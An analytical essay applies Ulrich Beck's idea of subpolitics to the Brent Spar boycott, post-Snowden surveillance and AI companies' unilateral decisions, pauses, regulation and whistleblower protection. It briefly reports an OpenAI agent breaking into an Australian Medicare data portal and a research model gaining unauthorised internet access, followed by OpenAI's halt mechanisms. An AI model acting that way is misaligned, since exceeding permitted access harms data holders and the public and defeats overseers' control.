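In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy in the North Sea, in the deep Atlantic. The British government had approved the plan. Greenpeace activists occupied the structure, and motorists, especially in Germany, stopped buying Shell petrol. The German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, raised the matter with the British prime minister, John Major. In June Shell abandoned the plan, although no parliament or court had ordered it to.

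Holzer and Sørensen report that Beck saw in this the outlines of a global public and thought that a global civil society discovers its power through such single cases. But he also considered these campaigns mainly symbols of a bad conscience and thought they left people dependent on the media's choice of images. The motorists could indeed take part with very little effort, by driving on to the next filling station.

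The campaign also got an important fact wrong. In September Greenpeace apologised to Shell and admitted that its sampling on board had been flawed. According to *Fantasy Themes and Rhetorical Visions in the Brent Spar Crisis* (1998), Greenpeace's reputation did not suffer, while Shell lost business at its filling stations and was paying 54,000 dollars a month to store the buoy.

Brent Spar fits Beck's hopes better than his formula about legitimation. The company had the consent of an elected government, and the people who stopped it had no mandate. In *Subpolitik als Metapolitik* (1998), Jain argues that subpolitical actors in general often have only their own power to rely on, that it is unclear for whom their self-appointed spokespeople speak, and that their networks soon develop informal hierarchies that are less transparent than official ones. He does not press the point about mandates,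 because he thinks it faults subpolitics simply for being subpolitics. He worries more that such campaigns get lost in details and forget the political and economic system as a whole. This criticism could be made of the Brent Spar boycott, which concerned one oil buoy and whose participants went on driving.

### Influence and binding decisions

In their 2003 article on subpolitics, Holzer and Sørensen trace the influence of such actors to two sources. The first is control over rewards and penalties. A company can threaten to move a factory, and customers can threaten to buy elsewhere. The second is the ability to absorb uncertainty, which means drawing a conclusion from doubtful evidence and having others accept it without checking the evidence themselves. Scientific experts do this all the time. Greenpeace did it on the Brent Spar, and its mistake shows that an organization can have this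 influence without being right.

Holzer and Sørensen agree with Beck that the political system has no monopoly on influence, but they doubt that every use of influence counts as politics. In their Danish article, they consider a narrower definition, in which politics means making decisions that bind a whole collective, including those who make them. Shell's retreat bound only Shell, but in 1998 the governments around the north-east Atlantic bound the whole industry by banning the dumping of disused offshore installations, with some exceptions.

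Beck's best reply, which Holzer and Sørensen themselves report, is that people take responsibility for a decision only when they recognise it as political. A manager who merely has influence can keep citing technical necessity. This is a practical reason to use the word "political" in an argument with a company, but it does not show that the company's decision is the same kind of thing as a law.

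### Mouffe on adversaries

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe criticizes Beck on different grounds in *On the Political* (2005). She holds that politics always involves a "we" and a "they", and that democracy works by turning enemies into adversaries who fight hard but accept each other's right to exist. Beck, like the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, believed that individualization had dissolved the old collective identities and that left and right were losing their meaning. Mouffe replies that the conflicts persist even when theorists stop naming them, and that people who reject the new modernity then look like backward fundamentalists rather than opponents with interests. She also argues that nobody can change the distribution of power without saying who holds it.

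Beck expected conflict. In the Prague lecture he takes from Kant the idea that dissent is normal in a republic, and that freedom includes acting on a different opinion as well as voicing it. In the 1993 book he predicts new conflicts over safety, foreigners and whether people can shape society at all, and even religious wars over genetics. He says that inventing politics requires Machiavelli's realism.

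The charge that Beck forgot conflict is unfair, but the charge about power is harder to answer. His new conflicts have no stable sides, since a person who feels safe from one hazard is exposed to another. Beck sees this as an opening for new coalitions, while Mouffe would see it as the reason they achieve so little. The motorists who boycotted Shell in 1995 won against a clear adversary within a few weeks, but had no such adversary afterwards.

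### Thin evidence

Mythen (2004), in *Ulrich Beck*, objects that Beck's large claims rest on little evidence. This is true of his claims about subpolitics. Beck offers striking cases but no way of telling how often citizens or professions succeed, or how many campaigns fail unnoticed. He claims that institutions change while looking the same from outside, and accepts that this has to be proved case by case, but he rarely supplies the proof.

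Holzer and Sørensen cite Danish surveys from the 1990s that classed about 30 percent of consumers as political consumers, people who buy or boycott goods out of concern for the community. Of these, 40 percent thought this was a good way to gain political influence. A quarter of all respondents wanted companies to take visible positions on important political questions. The figures support Beck's expectation that firms would have to justify themselves to their customers, but they are self-reported and do not show that companies changed anything as a result.

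### One word for power and protest

Gerard de Vries, in *What is political in sub-politics?* (2007), asks what the word "political" adds. He criticizes scholars of science and technology who wanted more public participation in technical decisions. He argues that they treat political actors as "mini-kings", each with preferences and plans to carry out, and neglect what the politics is about. He recommends Aristotle's view that politics concerns how the members of a community can live well together. Brown (2015), in *Politicizing Science*, likewise notes that this field has examined the concept of science far more closely than that of politics.

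Beck's geneticists change family life without planning to, so they are not mini-kings. The criticism applies better to *The Reinvention of Politics* (1993), where professions, groups and individuals compete to shape society. The book discusses at length who should take part, but says little about what they should try to achieve together.

Replying to de Vries in *Turning Around Politics*, Latour (2007) separates five meanings of "political". They range from the new connections that a technology creates between people and things to the administrative routines that nobody questions any more. On this view, an issue can be political in several ways in turn, which partly defends Beck's use of a single word. For example, a company's plan becomes the subject of a protest, which may lead to a law. Holzer and Sørensen similarly observe that the hidden side effects of business give protesters their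 agenda.

But the term "subpolitics" also obscures a difference in accountability. Neither an oil company nor the people boycotting it have a mandate from voters, but the company can carry out its decision alone, whereas a boycott fails unless thousands of strangers join it. Holzer and Sørensen's distinction between passive and active subpolitics doesn't quite capture this difference, because it depends on whether people intend to act politically. Founders of gene-editing companies who openly want to redirect human evolution are active by that test, yet they still answer to investors and not to the public.

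## Applying the idea to private technology companies

Beck wrote about digital technology again near the end of his life, after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about its mass surveillance in 2013. One programme, Prism, gave the agency access to data that American internet companies held. In *The Digital Freedom Risk*, written that year, Beck added the loss of digital freedom to his list of global risks, which already included climate change, nuclear power, financial crises and terrorism.

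### Beck on surveillance

Chernobyl started a public debate because nobody could overlook the accident. With surveillance, the catastrophe would be complete control over everyone's information. It would not hurt anyone or make them ill, and normally nobody would notice it. The public learned of the danger only because one insider revealed it. In LSE EUROPP's interview *Five minutes with Ulrich Beck* (2014), Beck finds some hope because people who foresee a catastrophe can still try to prevent it.

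Beck doubted that the state, users or existing institutions would help. Asking the state to protect citizens would be like asking a fox to guard chickens, because governments had built the system together with the companies, which he called "digital trusts". Users depended on social media and did not seem to fear control. Courts, parliaments and data protection officers "fail, even if they work", because their powers stop at national borders.

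The essay does not use the word "subpolitics", and its case differs from those Beck described in 1986, in which firms acted first and governments found out late. With Prism, a government agency was collecting the data itself, and secrecy kept voters from knowing what their representatives had allowed. Beck is therefore describing a problem in which state and company escape public control together.

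Beck returned to Snowden in "Digital risk: Failing of functioning institutions", a chapter of *The Metamorphosis of the World* (2016), which was published after his death. Elsewhere in the book he is more hopeful about digital communication, because it helps people in different countries see a global danger and respond to it as one public. He calls the wider idea "emancipatory catastrophism", meaning that the threat of catastrophe can produce common goods nobody planned. Castro Torres (2025) analyses this side of the theory in *Comunicación digital, catastrofismo emancipador y políticas de visibilidad*. Beck died almost eight years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so any application of his theory to today's AI companies comes from his readers.

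### What Beck's readers took from him

The closest application is *Risk, Innovation, and Democracy in the Digital Economy* (2017), by Dean Curran, a sociologist at the University of Calgary. It uses the theory of risk society to argue that digital innovation limits what a democracy can still decide, because the digital economy can create "social faits accomplis outside of democratic control". Curran discusses three cases: digital technology has changed how people spend time together and alone, AI threatens to increase unemployment and inequality, and always-on, constantly upgraded devices burden the environment. The first case is the most like IVF, since people bought their phones individually and no legislature considered how this would affect family life. The second was still largely a forecast in 2017.

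Other writers who apply Beck to AI have mostly used his account of danger, not his account of who decides. Ahuja (2013), in *Man and Machine*, quotes Beck's remark that modern risks escape the senses and applies it to expert systems and digital assistants, whose faults can stay hidden for years. Saponaro (2026), in *Generative AI as a tool and as a social actor*, uses "Beck's lenses" to examine harmful content and programs that imitate people and reproduce prejudice. *Risk Society* has material for both discussions, but neither discussion addresses the power to release such a system.

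*Towards a Beckian approach to social movements* does use subpolitics, though in the cultural sense. Its subject is football supporters who campaign against surveillance.

### Where AI companies resemble the clinic

Like the doctors in Beck's clinic, a leading AI company controls the research and applies the results itself. It trains a model, tests it, decides whether to release it and sells access to it. Unlike the medical profession, it has competitors, but few other organizations can afford to repeat the work. Neff (2025) reports in *Can Democracy Survive AI?* that two American companies control 55 percent of the world's cloud computing capacity.

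A company can also release a technology before legislators have debated how to regulate it. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Union had been working on an AI law for a year and a half, but the European Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators wrote most of those rules while millions of people were already using the product. In *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, Gane and Burrows (2026) describe a similar sequence in public services, where democratic oversight begins only once a company has a monopoly on the infrastructure. Their example is Palantir, a data analysis company whose contract with Britain's National Health Service had an initial value of £330 million. Neither Neff nor Gane and Burrows cite Beck.

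Palantir fits Beck's model of the clinic less well than ChatGPT does, because a public body signed Palantir's contract and could have refused it. The company's partnership with the government is closer to the one Beck saw behind Prism.

Governments also have to deal with the effects. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tighter rules. Beck described this sequence in 1986, except that here the state was the victim.

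Neff suggests why governments rarely act sooner. Britain's Labour government came to power in 2024 after years of slow growth and tied its economic plans to AI. One minister said the AI then available could raise productivity growth to 5 percent a year. Politicians find it hard to restrain an industry when they expect that much from it, and people who ask for rules soon get a reputation for opposing growth. Beck had seen politicians depend on industry in the same way in West Germany.

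### Two pauses in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two companies used their control over research to slow it down. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), this training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

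On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted the time to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

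Both decisions may well have been sensible, but the companies made them alone. OpenAI decided when to stop, what to repair and when the repairs were good enough to start again. The length of a pause matters to everyone if the models are as dangerous as their developers fear or as useful as they hope. The public had no more say in this caution than in the earlier haste, so both are subpolitics by Beck's definition.

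One objection is that stopping needs less justification than going ahead, because a pause imposes nothing new on anyone. That is true of the pause itself, but whoever can pause alone can also resume alone or withdraw a promise to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic's delay may also achieve little. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

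The pauses support Beck's argument, made about microelectronics, that managers make choices and cannot excuse them as technical necessity. A company that delays a training run by six weeks shows that the date was its own decision. Competition still limits how long a company can wait, and six weeks may be about as long as Anthropic thought it could.

### Known aims and private gains

Unlike Beck's geneticists, AI developers plan to change society. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to trying to build "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If it succeeds, the upheaval in employment will not be a side effect in Beck's sense, because replacing human work is part of the goal.

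The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have also warned of the end of humanity, according to *KI*, an article from the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW). In *Mesterséges intelligencia és a modernitás irracionalitása*, Sik (2026) finds it unusual for the people who profit most from a technology to point out its worst consequences, and thinks this is a reason to take the warnings seriously.

Others think the warnings strengthen the companies. Rudl (2026), in *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik*, complains that the industry has been warning for years but hardly anything has improved, partly because the industry sets the terms of the debate. Neff writes that at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, companies in effect presented themselves, rather than democratic governments, as humanity's only hope. Gane and Burrows argue that talk of AI safety often makes private control look legitimate.

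Sik and these critics can both be right, since a warning can be sincere and still benefit the person who gives it. If the critics are right, Beck's theory needs a correction. He thought that faith in progress had replaced consent. AI companies still promise progress, but some of them also claim authority on the grounds that the technology is dangerous and they are the careful ones. However, the firms Beck described planned in secret, whereas these companies' warnings tell legislators what may be coming, so a parliament that has heard them can't later claim ignorance.

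The people in charge also gain wealth and influence. Gane and Burrows focus on Peter Thiel, who backed OpenAI, co-founded Palantir and wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed "freedom and democracy are compatible". His position is very different from that of Beck's salaried geneticist. However, Gane and Burrows trace shared ideas without claiming to prove that the ideas caused anything, and one investor's opinions do not represent a whole industry.

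### When the law acts first

States intervene more than Beck's model of the fait accompli suggests. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Since August 2025 it has also placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, and its original timetable gave the Commission power to fine them from August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, in some cases until August 2028.

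Vargas and De Gregorio find in *The Transformation of Risk Regulation* that European digital law increasingly assesses risks by constitutional values, such as fundamental rights and democracy, and relies less on scientific evidence. Beck's complaint that lawmakers have to discuss medicine in terms set by doctors may therefore apply less to digital technology. Judges need doctors to define brain death, but they can define discrimination without engineers, even if they may need an engineer's help to find it in a model.

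The EU's AI Act does not require a licence to train a model, whereas a British IVF clinic needs one to treat patients. Companies developing the most powerful models must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks, but they still decide for themselves whether to begin the work.

The United States has acted earlier in the process, though for another purpose. Since 19 November 2026 a rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). In early December Congress was considering stricter controls. The Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in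 The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

A government that can do this to a foreign company can also regulate a technology early, instead of only dealing with the consequences. The rule is meant to hold back a rival country, and it leaves American companies free to train what they like at home. Beck attributed the state's late response to the way investment and secrecy work, but in the case of American AI companies in 2026, it looks more like a deliberate choice by the government.

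### May a company decide within the law?

Defenders of the companies can say that a firm acting within the law needs no further permission. Elected legislators wrote the law and can change it, courts can make the firm pay for damage, and customers are free not to use its products. If every invention needed public consent beforehand, a majority could block anything unfamiliar. Beck himself disliked the idea of a parliament that approves inventions.

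*Künstliche Intelligenz ist zu gefährlich für ein paar Superreiche*, from the economic research institute DIW Berlin, accepts that leaving important tasks to private companies is often right, but argues that it no longer is for a technology as powerful as AI. Under the test in Freese's *If the Risk Is Social, the Decision Cannot Remain Private* (2026), a risky decision can stay private while the losses fall mainly on the company and its owners, but not when the company keeps much of the gain and others bear part of the loss. Chemical plants and car makers also put strangers at risk, so the test needs a threshold, which Freese does not give. AI companies are an easier case than most because they themselves describe consequences that reach far beyond their own finances.

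*Transversal Politics of Big Tech* (Monsees, Liebetrau and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why the two sides argue about different things. In one part, the political scientist Swati Srivastava separates three kinds of corporate responsibility, using a question that Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg once asked about executives in California making decisions for two billion people. Legal responsibility concerns whether the executives follow the rules and avoid lawsuits, and social responsibility concerns the company's reputation with its users. Political responsibility concerns whether the company has the right to decide for these people at all, and on whose authority. Like DIW Berlin and Freese, Srivastava makes the argument without drawing on Beck.

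Complying with the law is enough for most products, because the law is long established, the possible damage is limited and a court can order compensation. It is not enough when the legislature has not yet considered the product, or when an accident could cost more than the company owns. Beck made the second point about nuclear power stations.

### Employees and critics

In 1986 Beck wanted people to have a right to criticise their own profession or employer. After Snowden's disclosures, he went further and asked whether the law should oblige the major digital companies to accept a "whistleblower union" and a professional duty of resistance. He was impressed that a single employee could threaten a system when no army or revolution had done so.

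California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives some AI employees part of what Beck asked for. Developers of the most powerful models may not punish or silence employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general protection for people who report illegal acts.

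SB 53 protects reports to managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities, but not to journalists. It would not have covered Snowden, who was a contractor and went to the press. Nor does it help an engineer who thinks a lawful product will harm schools or put thousands of clerks out of work, although Beck's argument was largely about such consequences. The law doesn't require employees to speak up, and those who do can't stop the training run.

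Outsiders have used publicity instead. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories. The organizers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

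This is cultural subpolitics much as Beck imagined it, with experts criticising other experts in public while the company was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic announced its delay twelve days after the statement. The timing alone does not show that the critics influenced the decision, and the company may have been planning the delay for some time. The 14-day wait addresses part of their complaint by limiting how quickly Anthropic can use one model to develop the next, but Anthropic chose the number of days and can change it.
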